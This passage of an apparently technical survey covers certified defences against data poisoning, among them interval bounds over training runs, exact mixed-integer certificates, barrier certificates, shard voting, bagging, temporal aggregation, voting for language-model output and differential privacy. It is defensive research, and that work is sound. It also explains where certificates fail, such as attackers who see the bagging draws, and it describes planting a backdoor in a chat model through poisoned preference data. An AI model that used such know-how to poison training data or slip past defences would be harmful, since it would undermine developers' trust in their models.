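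Within each stage, this attacker is offline, and its poison appears at random points in the training order. It benefits from knowing that the preference data will come after the example answers and could undo their effect.

Even an attacker limited to web pages might influence the timing in this coarse way. Many developers now end pretraining with a phase that gives extra weight to sources they consider high-quality. Poison in such a source could reach the model late in pretraining, and perhaps more than once, however the data is shuffled. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether poison persists differently in these phases.

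## Certificates computed step by step along a training run

An experiment can show that one attack works, but not that every other attack would fail. One way to get a guarantee against all permitted attacks is to track, at each training step, every model that such an attack could have produced. If all the models possible at the end of training give the same answer for some input, no permitted attack could have changed that answer.

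### Tracking every reachable model

Abstract Gradient Training does this with intervals. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* set out the method, and *Abstract Gradient Training* extended it in November 2025. For each parameter, the defender stores the lowest and highest values it could have. The two are equal at the start, because the attacker can't change the initial parameters. Each training step then has three parts:

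1. Bound the gradient of every example in the batch, over all parameter values inside the current intervals. This means going forwards and then backwards through the network with a lowest and highest value for every intermediate quantity.
2. Work out the lowest and highest average gradient that the attacker could cause by altering up to *n* examples in the batch.
3. Update the intervals. The new upper end is the old upper end minus the learning rate times the lowest average gradient, and the new lower end is the old lower end minus the learning rate times the highest.

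An attacker who can replace examples with anything could create gradients of any size, so the learner has to clip them. It cuts every component of every example's gradient to the range from −κ to κ. For each parameter, in a batch of *b* examples, the bounds are then

highest average = (1/*b*) × [sum of the *b* − *n* largest upper bounds + *n*κ]

lowest average = (1/*b*) × [sum of the *b* − *n* smallest lower bounds − *n*κ]

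In a small example, the model has one parameter, currently 0, and the four gradients in the batch are 0.2, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3. The learning rate is 0.1, κ is 1 and the attacker can replace one example. The attacker gets the highest average gradient, 0.475, by replacing −0.1 with 1, and the lowest, −0.15, by replacing 0.4 with −1. The parameter therefore ends the step between −0.0475 and 0.015, compared with −0.02 under clean training. In the next step, even the clean gradients are uncertain, because they depend on where in that interval the parameter is.

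If the attacker can change examples only slightly, the learner doesn't need to clip gradients. The defender bounds each gradient with and without the permitted change and adds the *n* largest differences.

After the last step, the defender uses the final intervals to bound the model's outputs for a given input. The defender certifies the prediction if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

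The defender can compute these certificates from data that may already contain poison. If at most *n* examples differ from the clean dataset, the clean dataset is one of the alternatives that the intervals cover. A certified prediction is therefore the one that training on the clean dataset would have produced, with the same order and clipping.

### A budget for each batch or for the whole dataset

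Both papers let the attacker alter *n* examples in every batch. Their certificates therefore cover an attacker who alters *n* examples in the whole dataset, but may not cover one who alters *n* + 1, because all of them could fall in the same batch. The stated budget for the dataset is *n*, although the calculation allows for far more poison.

A certificate can greatly overstate the attack if it assumes that all the poisoned points can appear in every batch. Suppose training consists of 100 batches of 100 examples, the attacker has five poisoned points, the learning rate is 0.1, and the learner clips each example's gradient to norm 1. Replacing one example changes its gradient for any single parameter by at most 2, from −1 to 1, so five replacements change the batch average by at most 0.1 and the parameter by at most 0.01. If the attacker can make five replacements in every batch, the parameter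 shifts by up to 1.0 in total. If each poisoned point appears only once, the total shift is at most 0.01, whether or not the points share a batch. These figures ignore effects on later gradients. Training for more epochs raises both totals in proportion, so the first bound remains a hundred times too large.

(For models with many parameters, clipping each component is also weaker than clipping the norm. A gradient with a million components, all equal to 1, has length 1,000.)

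The extra allowance does extend the guarantee to a stronger, online attacker who watches the model and alters up to *n* fresh examples in each batch. This is because the intervals at every step include the result of any *n* alterations to the batch, starting from any reachable model.

*Abstract Gradient Training* suggests a less pessimistic calculation for an attacker who doesn't know the order. If the poisoned points fall into batches at random, the defender can bound the chance that any batch gets more than *n* of them. In the example, with 50 poisoned points among the 10,000, only about 0.1% of shuffles would put more than five in some batch. A calculation that allows five per batch would then cover 50 poisoned points instead of five, with 99.9% probability for one epoch, as long as the shuffle is random and hidden from the attacker.

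The intervals apply only to the order in which the learner used the data. To cover every order, the defender can take the highest and lowest gradients in the whole dataset at each step, instead of those in the current batch. That would also cover the attacks of Shumailov and colleagues, which reorder or repeat clean examples. But if some clean examples have gradients near 1 and others near −1, with an average near 0, the bound would have to allow a shift of about 0.1 per step, or 10 over the run.

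### Why the intervals keep widening

The update rule has a side effect that matters for any question about order. Subtracting the new lower end from the new upper end gives

new width = old width + learning rate × (highest average gradient − lowest average gradient)

The last term is never negative, so an interval can't shrink. In real learners, the effect of early poison fades, as it does in the moving average in the first section, but the intervals can't reflect this.

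Suppose the moving-average learner receives one altered point, at step 1, and only clean data afterwards. The true uncertainty starts at 0.1 and shrinks by a tenth at each step, to about three millionths after 100 steps. The interval calculation assumes that the estimate *w* and its gradient *w* − *z* can take their worst values independently. Without clipping, its interval therefore grows by a tenth at each step and ends about 1,250 wide, although the estimate always lies between 0 and 1.

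*Abstract Gradient Training* measures this looseness on a classifier with ten parameters and 128 training examples, where the attacker can flip one label. The dataset is small enough to try every flip. The table gives the widths of the final intervals, summed over the ten parameters.

| Calculation | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Linear approximation of the whole run | 207.7 | 3 minutes |
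| Exact, restarting after every batch | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact, restarting after every five batches | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact, whole run of 14 batches at once | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

The exact calculation for the whole run gives the narrowest possible intervals, because some label flip reaches each endpoint. The simple intervals are 22 times as wide. Most of that excess remains even when the calculation is exact within each batch, because it starts each batch from only the intervals left by the previous one. Those intervals don't include which parameter values can occur together or which label the attacker has already flipped, so the calculation in effect lets the attacker flip another.

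### What the intervals have certified

Training with interval calculations typically takes less than twice as long as normal training, but the guarantees are useful only in favourable settings. Large batches help by diluting the poison, and short runs help by limiting how far the intervals widen. Results are weaker for larger networks and multi-class problems.

One experiment used a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons to predict household electricity use, training it in batches of 10,000. The error bounds stayed informative even when the attacker could slightly change every training example. In two larger experiments, only the last layers were fine-tuned on possibly poisoned data, after the rest of the network had been trained on trusted data. One network classified retinal scans in batches of 6,000, half of them from a disease category that the attacker could mislabel. Its certified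 accuracy stayed above the accuracy before fine-tuning until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong. The other network predicted steering angles for a car, and the attacker could shift 300 labels by up to 0.01.

On handwritten digits with flipped labels, a vote among 3,000 separately trained models gave stronger guarantees than the intervals at every budget tested. Training those models took about 20 hours, while computing the intervals took a few seconds. Simulated attacks in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* also moved the parameters much less than the intervals allowed, though stronger attacks might have moved them further.

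### Solving the whole run as one problem

In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues removed the remaining looseness by putting the attack, every training step and the final test predictions into a single optimisation problem. The problem is a mixed-integer programme, in which some variables can take any value in a range and others must be whole numbers. Each training example has a variable that is 1 if the attacker alters it and 0 if not, and these variables add up to at most *n*. The budget therefore applies to the whole dataset, and an altered example stays altered in every epoch. Other equations describe the gradients and updates, and another yes-or-no variable records the model's prediction on each test example.

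The solver looks for the attack that causes the most errors. As it runs, it keeps the best attack found so far and a proven upper bound on the errors any attack could cause. When the best attack reaches this bound, the certificate is exact. If time runs out first, the bound is still a valid certificate.

The price is scale. All the experiments used a single linear layer:

| Task | Training examples | Attacker's budget |
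|---|---|---|
| Two species of iris | 80 | Replace 8 examples |
| Two interlocking half-moons | 100 | Flip labels; exact answers for up to 5 |
| Progression of diabetes | 320 | Shift 50 labels by up to 0.5 |

Each problem had a time limit of one hour on eight processor threads. In the half-moons data, there are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and nearly 1.2 billion ways to choose six. On the diabetes data, the optimal attack made the training loss oscillate, so the model never settled. Earlier methods based on intervals or step-by-step relaxations certified 0% accuracy in every setting tested.

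Even though the certificate is exact, it covers only the training order it was computed for. In the moving-average example, ten points with 0.005% of the influence in the certified run could have 65% in a run with a different order.

A defender could test a random sample of training orders to estimate how many would fail certification. If 100 independently drawn orders all passed, the defender could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 3% of orders would fail. This would hold even if the attacker knew the order, because each calculation already assumes that. At an hour each, the 100 calculations would take about four days for one small linear model.

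### Barrier certificates

Instead of calculating the set of reachable models, a defender can try to draw a line that no training run can cross. Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, borrowed this idea from control theory, where engineers use it to prove that a machine never enters a dangerous state. Here the state is the vector of parameters θ, and a state is unsafe if the model's test accuracy is more than a chosen amount below that of a cleanly trained model. The budget limits how much the attacker can change each example's features, and the aim is to find the largest change for which the final model stays safe. A barrier certificate is a function *B* with three properties:

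- *B*(θ) ≤ 0 at every possible starting point.
- *B*(θ) > 0 at every unsafe θ.
- If *B*(θ) ≤ 0, then *B* is still at most 0 after one training step on any permitted poisoned data.

A run that starts at or below zero can then never rise above it, so it can never become unsafe.

*B* must be at most 0 at the initial parameters, but an untrained model guesses at random, so those parameters would be unsafe if training ended there. Taheri and colleagues avoid this conflict in their proof by comparing poisoned and clean models at the same step. But then the same parameters can be safe at the start and unsafe at the end, and a function of the parameters alone has the same value in both cases.

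The later version by Taheri and Zamani (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*, makes *B* depend on the step *t* as well. It also allows for randomness in training, such as the random choice of batches. For a run of *T* steps and a probability ρ, the conditions become:

- *B*(θ, 0) ≤ 1 − ρ at every possible starting point.
- *B*(θ, *T*) ≥ 1 at every unsafe θ.
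- From any θ, and for any permitted poison, the expected value of *B* after step *t* is at most *B*(θ, *t* − 1).

The third condition makes *B* a supermartingale, a random quantity that never rises on average. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) uses the same property to bound the chance that an autonomous system leaves a safe region. Chaining the third condition over all the steps gives

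E[*B*(θ(*T*), *T*)] ≤ *B*(θ(0), 0) ≤ 1 − ρ

If *B* is never negative, Markov's inequality says that the probability of *B* reaching 1 is at most its expected value. Every unsafe final model has *B* ≥ 1, so

P(final model is unsafe) ≤ P(*B*(θ(*T*), *T*) ≥ 1) ≤ 1 − ρ

The final model is therefore safe with probability at least ρ. Taheri and Zamani's slides on the theorem don't list the requirement that *B* is never negative, but the last step of the proof needs it. Without it, *B* could end at 1 in half of all runs and at −1 in the other half. Its average would then be 0, which would seem to guarantee safety even though half the runs ended unsafe.

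The moving-average learner gives a barrier that one can write down. Suppose each of the 100 steps has a 10% chance of being poisoned, every clean number is 0, and an estimate of 0.5 or more is unsafe. Let

*B*(*w*, *t*) = 2 × [0.9^(100 − *t*) *w* + 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^(100 − *t*))]

The bracket is the expected final estimate if the attacker sets every later poisoned value to 1. No other choice gives a higher expectation, so *B* can't rise on average. *B* starts at about 0.2 and is at least 1 whenever the final estimate is unsafe, so the final estimate is below 0.5 with probability at least 80%. This bound is conservative because the calculation uses only the average of *B*.

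The intervals of Abstract Gradient Training also fit these conditions. Let *B* be 0 inside the intervals at step *t* and 1 outside them. No permitted update can move the parameters outside the intervals, so if the final intervals contain no unsafe model, all three conditions hold with ρ = 1.

### An attacker who changes its poison at every step

The third condition has to hold for every permitted poison at every step, whatever the current parameters. Suppose the attacker looks at the model and picks a new perturbation before the learner makes its random draw. The expected value of *B* still doesn't rise, so the chain of inequalities holds, and the conditions appear to cover this online attacker. This is an inference, because the theorem is stated with a limit on the poison's size and nothing about when the attacker chooses it. Bose and colleagues designed their certificates, covered later,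 for such adaptive attackers.

The attacker must choose its action before the random draw. For example, a learner might add 0.1 × *a* × *s* to its parameter at each step, where the attacker picks *a* between −1 and 1 and a coin toss sets *s* to 1 or −1. If the attacker picks *a* before the toss, the average change is zero. If it sees the result first, it can raise the parameter by 0.1 every time. An attacker who knows the training order, or anyone who has the random seed, in effect knows the result of every toss in advance.

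The draws must also be independent of what has already happened. Standard treatments, such as *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025), define the noise as independent draws from one distribution. That fits SGD with replacement but not reshuffling, where each batch depends on the ones before it and the last batch of an epoch is fully determined by them. A barrier for reshuffled training would have to depend on which examples remain, even against an offline attacker.

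### Checking the conditions by sampling

For a neural network, nobody can write down *B* or check it at every point. Taheri and colleagues instead trained a second network to act as *B*, using between 2,000 and 4,000 poisoned runs in the main experiments, and then tested it on fresh ones. If a randomly drawn test case had a chance greater than ε of breaking the conditions, then *N* independent cases would all pass with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^*N*. To keep that below β, the defender needs

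*N* ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

With 1,800 test runs and β = 0.0001, ε is about 0.5%. The table shows some of the results, all with 99.99% confidence. "Observed" is the largest change at which the sampled models still met the accuracy target, so the certified value can't exceed it.

| Data and network | Images poisoned | Accuracy guaranteed | Certified change | Observed | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 100% | 90% | 0.13 per pixel | 0.14 | 0.5% |
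| House numbers, fully connected | 10% | 80% | 0.23 per pixel | 0.25 | 0.6% |
| House numbers, residual | 90% | 75% | 0.92 per image | 1.21 | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 20% | 70% | 0.52 per image | 0.61 | 1.5% |

(The figures per image are Euclidean distances, which combine the changes to all pixels.)

These networks and budgets are far beyond what the exact method can handle, but the guarantee is only probabilistic. The probability ε describes cases drawn at random from the defender's own simulated attacks. If 0.5% of the possible perturbations break the certificate, a real attacker can search for one of those. The simulated attacks also fixed their poison before training, so the sampling gives no assurance about an attacker who adapts during the run, even though the conditions themselves would cover such an attacker.

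The test of the third condition is also incomplete, because the procedure Taheri and colleagues describe samples only the initial and final parameters of each run, while the proof requires the condition to hold at every step in between. A simpler test would give much the same assurance without a barrier. If a defender trained 1,800 models on freshly drawn poisoned datasets and all ended up safe, the same formula would show, with the same confidence, that at most 0.5% of such runs end unsafe.

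Taheri and Zamani also learn their barrier from samples, so their certificates involve both of the probabilities distinguished at the start of this report. One is ρ, which is over the randomness of training, and the other is the confidence that the sampled check hasn't missed a violation.

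## Defences that split the data and take a vote

Computing the certificates in the previous section requires tracking how poison affects a model during training, which makes them either loose or practical only for small models. A defender can avoid that calculation by training many models on separate parts of the data and letting them vote. The defence then depends only on how many models the poison can affect, however badly it damages each one.

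### One shard for each example

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turned this idea into a deterministic certificate. The defender splits the training set into parts called shards, using a hash function that turns each example's content into a number to choose its shard. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by the number of shards and use the remainder. The defender then trains one model on each shard and predicts the label that gets the most votes.

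Count each insertion or deletion of an example as one change, and suppose the winning label leads every rival by at least 2*k* + 1 votes. Then no attack with *k* changes can alter the result:

1. Each change affects only one shard, so *k* changes affect at most *k* shards.
2. The other models train on exactly the same data as before, so they vote as before.
3. At worst, an affected model switches its vote from the winner to the rival, which cuts the lead by two.
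4. The lead is therefore still at least (2*k* + 1) − 2*k* = 1.

Suppose 100 models cast 70 votes for "cat", 20 for "dog" and 10 for other labels. The lead is 50, and the largest *k* for which 2*k* + 1 is at most 50 is 24. After 24 changes, "cat" still wins by at least 46 to 44, but one more could produce a tie. (Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the label with the lower number, so *k* rises to 25 if that label is "cat".)

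Altering an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in another shard. A certificate for 24 changes therefore covers only 12 altered images. Flipping a label affects only one shard, because an image's shard depends on its pixel sum, not its label.

### Why the models must ignore the input order

Step 2 of the proof requires each model to depend only on the contents of its own shard. Ordinary training code can easily violate this. Suppose the defender assigns examples to shards in turn, following file order. Someone who inserts one example at the top of the file moves every other example to the next shard, which changes every model. Assigning each example by a hash of its content prevents this, because its shard then doesn't depend on the rest of the dataset.

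Shuffling can cause the same problem. Suppose the code shuffles the whole dataset before dividing it, and an attacker adds one example. Even with the same seed, the generator can produce a completely different permutation. Every shard may then have its examples in a new order, and since the result of SGD depends on order, every model may change. An attacker could also cause this by rearranging the file, without changing any example.

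Levine and Feizi sort each shard by pixel values and labels before training, then run SGD from a fixed seed. They use the shard's number as its seed because models with different seeds are less likely to make the same mistakes. If the defender drew new seeds for every run, two runs on identical data could produce different votes, and there would be no single clean result to certify.

They also found a less obvious way for one poisoned image to slightly influence all the models. The code they had adapted scaled every image using constants computed from the whole training set. They fixed this by computing the constants separately for each shard.

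With these precautions, the certificate holds even if the attacker knows the order, the seeds and everything else about training. The proof already assumes that every model whose shard the attacker alters is compromised, so the certificate is the same for an order-aware attacker as for an offline one. It fails if someone can rearrange the batches after the sort or tamper with the random number generator.

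### The price of small shards

More shards mean more votes for the attacker to overturn, but also less data for each model. The table shows this trade-off in Levine and Feizi's experiments. The last column gives the number of changes after which at least half of the test images would still be labelled correctly.

| Dataset | Shards | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
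|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

Nine changes to the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 amount to only four altered images. The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change labels but not images, because every model can then learn general visual features from the whole unlabelled dataset. In that setting, the predictions for half of the CIFAR-10 test images were guaranteed to stay the same despite 392 flipped labels, and the vote was 89% accurate.

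Other defences may be unable to improve much on this trade-off. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that if a learner needs *n* clean examples to make an accurate prediction, a dataset of *N* examples can tolerate a number of poisoned examples roughly proportional to *N*/*n*. Voting can come within a constant factor of that limit, because *N* examples can be split into about *N*/*n* shards of *n* examples each. This requires the most data-efficient learner possible, so more data-efficient learners would still raise the certificates.

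The standard certificate assumes that one change to a model's training data is enough to control its vote, which is usually far too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flipped labels it would take to move each model's vote to each other label, then finds the fewest flips that would overturn the majority. On CIFAR-10, this method with ten shards certified the median test image against up to 26.5% more flipped labels than the standard certificate did with 1,000 shards. These results cover only flipped labels and infinitely wide networks, which the defender can analyse as a simpler kind of model without running SGD.

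### Random subsamples instead of fixed shards

Bagging is an older method that trains each model on a random subsample of the data, so the same example can appear in several subsamples. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived a certificate for it. Each model trains on *m* examples drawn with replacement from a dataset of *n*. For a given input, let *p*₁ be the probability that such a model chooses the most likely label, and *p*₂ the probability that it chooses the runner-up. If the attacker alters *r* examples, a subsample avoids them all with probability (1 − *r*/*n*)^*m*. The most likely label stays the same as long as, apart from tiny rounding terms,

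*p*₁ − *p*₂ > 2 × [1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)^*m*]

This is the same argument as for shards, with probabilities in place of vote counts. The bracketed term is the chance that poison reaches a model, and each affected model can again reduce the winner's lead by two votes. The models don't need fixed seeds or sorted data, because *p*₁ and *p*₂ also average over the randomness in training.

With 10 poisoned points in 10,000, a random subsample of 100 avoids them all with probability 0.999^100, or about 0.905. Poison therefore reaches about 9.5% of the models, and a prediction can be certified only if the winning class leads by just over 19 percentage points. Fixed shards do almost as well, because if the defender splits the same data into 100 shards, ten flipped labels reach at most 10% of the models.

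Nobody can train a model on every possible subsample, so Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models and used the models' votes to estimate *p*₁ and *p*₂. They allowed a 0.1% chance that at least one of the 10,000 test images received a wrong certificate. On handwritten digits, with subsamples of 100 examples, they certified a correct label for 91.1% of the test images against 100 poisoned examples out of 60,000.

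### When the attacker sees the draws first

The figure of 0.90 applies only if the attacker picks its ten points without knowing the draws. If the attacker has seen a particular subsample, it can corrupt one of that subsample's examples, and the probability that the subsample avoids the poison falls to zero.

The share of models an attacker can reach depends on how many models vote. If 100 models each draw 100 examples from 10,000, an example appears in one subsample on average, but by chance about six examples appear in six or more. Ten well-chosen examples can therefore reach roughly half of the models, enough to threaten even a unanimous vote. With 1,000 models, the most useful ten reach only about a fifth. The attacker's advantage from choosing examples shrinks further as the number of models grows, because every example then appears in nearly the same share of subsamples.

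If the attacker can see the draws, the 0.1% failure rate no longer holds either, although that figure seems to concern only the defender's own estimate. The estimate is valid only if the 1,000 subsamples are a fair sample of all possible ones, which they are not if the attacker chose its poison to suit them. The models might even vote for the attacker's label by a large margin, and the defender would then certify it.

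Chen, Li and colleagues worked out what bagging guarantees when the draws are fixed and known in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022). An attacker who can find a set of examples that together appear in more than half of the subsamples can control every prediction. The table shows how many of 10,000 predictions on pictures of clothing Chen and colleagues could certify. They used 50 models, each trained on about 1,200 of the 60,000 images, and expressed the attacker's budget as a percentage of the number of models.

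| Method | Budget 5% | Budget 10% | Budget 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subsamples, probabilistic certificate | 6,897 | 6,633 | 5,214 |
| Random subsamples, known draws | 7,432 | 0 | 0 |
| Subsamples chosen by a hash | 9,576 | 9,307 | 8,671 |

At a budget of 5%, the calculation with known draws certifies more than the probabilistic one, because the defender can count the actual votes and needs no safety margin for estimation. At 10%, or five changes, the calculation with known draws certifies nothing. In this experiment, the certificate for known draws is stronger than the probabilistic one only at the smallest budget, although Chen and colleagues rank it higher in general.

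Their remedy is to choose the subsamples with hash functions, which limits how many models any one example can reach. In this experiment, where the sizes of the 50 subsamples add up to the size of the dataset, their method is the same as Levine and Feizi's partition. They also account for the attacker having to use one poisoned dataset against all the test images, whereas the usual count assumes a new one for each image. This raised the number of certified predictions at five changes from 9,307 to 9,410.

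### Limiting the attacker's time

A budget that counts examples is of little use when poison is cheap, since someone who can post one web page can often post thousands. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit the attacker's time instead. Every example has a birth date, which is the period when it became available for collection. The attacker may insert and delete any number of examples, but it can't forge their dates. Two measures describe the attack:

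- *Earliness* is how long before the end of data collection the attack began: last collection period − earliest poisoned period + 1.
- *Duration* is how long the attack lasted: latest poisoned period − earliest poisoned period + 1.

If collection ends in month 24 and the attacker was active from month 15 to month 17, the earliness is ten months and the duration is three months.

Temporal aggregation trains one new model per period on the data from the latest *n* periods. The most recent models then vote. An attack with earliness τ can affect only the newest τ models, so the defender gives all their votes to the rival and checks whether the winner still leads. An attack with duration τ can affect up to τ + *n* − 1 consecutive models. The affected models could be anywhere in the sequence, so the defender repeats the check for every possible position.

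The certified earliness therefore depends on which models disagree with the majority. Suppose 24 models, each trained on a single month of data, vote 18 to 6. If the six dissenters are the newest models, the attacker gains nothing by controlling them, and the certificate covers an earliness of up to 11 months. If they are the oldest, the certificate covers an earliness of only five months. The certified duration is five months in both cases.

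Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines published between 2012 and 2017. The task was to predict which of 41 sections a headline came from, using only data from earlier months. With 24 models, each trained on one month of headlines, they certified what they call a sizable share of the test headlines against attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier or lasted up to 6–9 months, even if the attacker replaced every headline in that time.

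Even the best single model in Wang and Feizi's comparison, trained on the latest month alone, was right only 54% of the time. Older data often helped little, and on world news it reduced accuracy from 59% with one month of training data to 26% with twelve, because the news had changed. All the models also shared a language model trained by others, and the guarantee does not cover poison in that model's training data.

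### Whether the temporal proof covers an online attacker

Bose and colleagues describe the attacker in this work as poisoning the data "in one shot" rather than dynamically, but the proof also covers an attacker who watches each monthly model and uses what it learns to design the next month's poison. Such an attack still ends with one fixed set of data for each month, and only the months in which the attacker was active differ from the clean ones. The theorem holds for every such collection of data, however the attacker arrived at it, because models trained only on untouched months come out exactly the same and the proof already treats all the others as compromised.

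Some of these guarantees can weaken if honest data depend on earlier models. Suppose an attacker stops in March, but the poisoned chatbot has already misled users, who then submit different feedback in April from what they would have given without the attack. The earliness certificate still holds, because it allows for any change to data collected after the attack began. The duration certificate holds only if the duration includes all the months in which honest data changed. Deep Partition Aggregation has a similar weakness, because changes in honest users' behaviour could affect every shard.

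The temporal certificate also holds only if the attack is recent or short. It gives no protection against an attacker who corrupts a small part of the data in every period, like the attacker in Bose and colleagues' work.

### Voting on what a language model writes

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token affects later ones, so a certificate for the tenth token is meaningless if the attacker can change the second. Ghitu and Wicker extended voting to this setting in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (February 2026). They assume the attacker knows the model's architecture, the dataset, the settings and the training order. As with images, this knowledge doesn't weaken the certificate, provided each model depends only on its own shard.

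Ghitu and Wicker certify two properties. A token is *stable* if no attack within the budget can change it, and *valid* if no such attack can turn it into a particular harmful token. They certify stability with Levine and Feizi's rule. For validity, Ghitu and Wicker introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation, which calculates the fewest votes an attacker would have to move to make the harmful token win. The attacker moves the fewest by taking votes from the leading token until it is level with the second, then from both until they are level with the third, and so on.

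Suppose 100 models cast 40 votes for "Sorry", 35 for "Unfortunately", none for "Sure", and the rest for various other words. Stability holds for at most two changed votes, because "Sorry" leads by only five. But to make "Sure" win, the attacker must change at least 25 votes, because "Sure" has to overtake both leading words. A certificate of validity would therefore cover 24 changed votes.

The certificate for a sequence of tokens is only as strong as the certificate for its weakest token. The models also have to vote on each token before any of them can generate the next one. Ghitu and Wicker reduce this delay by letting the models vote on whole phrases, but the votes may then be split among many slightly different phrasings.

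The paper's largest experiment split 50,000 examples of software tool calls into 500 shards and fine-tuned a copy of a language model with about a billion parameters on each shard, training only a small set of added parameters. For the median test case, the certified budget was 249, close to the maximum of 250 for 500 votes. The paper describes this as 0.5% of the training data, but its definition counts insertions and deletions, so the number of altered examples could be only half as large.

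The vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A certificate protects whichever answer wins the vote, even a wrong one. Producing an answer with all 500 models took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. With enough hardware, running them in parallel could cut this to 0.3 seconds. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers up to six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median budget to 163.

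Ghitu and Wicker also split a dataset of human preferences into 20 shards and used it to train three chat models to avoid harmful answers. With 20 votes, the 2*k* + 1 rule can certify at most nine changes. The first token was stable against one change for 86% to 95% of prompts, but against nine changes for only 10% to 46%. Validity was easier to certify. For 96% to 99% of prompts, no set of five changes could force the first token of a known unsafe answer. The models chose tokens partly at random, so these guarantees also require fixed seeds when generating text.

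The vote also worked well against a real attack. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to plant a backdoor, the backdoor succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the vote. The certificate can't explain this improvement, because so much poison would reach all 20 shards. One possible reason is that each of the 20 models trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model.

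All these guarantees cover only the data used for fine-tuning, and the models share an underlying language model that the defender has to trust. Covering pretraining in the same way would be much harder. To withstand the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, a vote would need a lead of 501 votes, which requires at least 501 separately pretrained models. Their largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens. Dividing these among 501 models would leave about half a billion each. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for theirs.

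## Differential privacy and the secrecy of the batches

Whereas voting limits how many models a poisoned example can reach, differential privacy adds noise to limit how much any example can change a single model. It was originally meant to stop a trained model from revealing too much about any one person's data, but a model that barely depends on any one example is also hard to poison with a few examples.

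Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one example. A randomised learner is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

P(model trained on D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(model trained on D′ is in S) + δ

These probabilities are over the learner's own random choices. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one example can raise or lower the probability of any outcome by only about a tenth of its value. A positive δ allows rare outcomes to break this limit.

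Private SGD, usually called DP-SGD, changes ordinary SGD in three ways:

1. It draws each batch at random, in most proofs by including every example independently with probability *q* (Poisson sampling).
2. It clips each example's gradient to a length of at most *C*.
3. It adds normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ*C*, to the sum of the clipped gradients.

Clipping limits how far one example can push the model in a step, and the noise hides a push of that size.

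### How privacy limits poisoning

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this property into a guarantee against poisoning. Their attacker knows the whole dataset and the learner, including the distribution of the noise, but not the noise the learner will actually draw. It can alter, add or delete up to *k* examples. It wants to make some cost small, such as the squared distance between the learned model and a model it has chosen. Let *J*(D) be the expected cost when the learner trains on clean data. If δ = 0 and the cost is never negative, every poisoned dataset D̃ satisfies

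*J*(D̃) ≥ e^(−*k*ε) *J*(D)

If the poisoned data differ from the clean data by a single change, then by differential privacy the probability that the cost exceeds any given level is at most e^ε times as high on the clean data as on the poisoned data. The expected cost is the integral of these probabilities over all levels, so the same bound applies to it. Making *k* changes one at a time multiplies the bound by e^ε each time, which gives a factor of e^(*k*ε).

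The attacker must therefore change at least seven examples to halve its expected cost against a learner with ε = 0.1. If the attacker instead wants to increase some harm, changing *k* examples can multiply the expected harm by at most e^(*k*ε). The guarantee is weaker when δ is positive, because after enough changes the lower bound on the attacker's cost falls to zero.

Ma and colleagues also attacked two simpler private learners, one that adds noise to the function it minimises and one that adds noise to the finished model. The attacks worked once the attacker could change enough examples, but they did less damage than the theorem allows, so either better attacks exist or the learners are better protected than the theorem guarantees.

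### What hidden batches add

An example that isn't in the batch can't affect that step. Suppose a step is ε-private even for someone who knows the batch, and some outcome has probability *A* without the attacker's example in the dataset. Once the attacker adds the example, the learner leaves it out of the batch with probability 1 − *q*, and the outcome still has probability *A*. With probability *q* the learner draws it, and the outcome then has a probability of at most e^ε *A*. Overall, the probability is at most

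(1 − *q*)*A* + *q*e^ε*A* = [1 + *q*(e^ε − 1)] *A*

The comparison in the other direction gives a smaller ratio, so someone who can't see the batch faces a step with the lower privacy parameter

ε′ = ln(1 + *q*(e^ε − 1))

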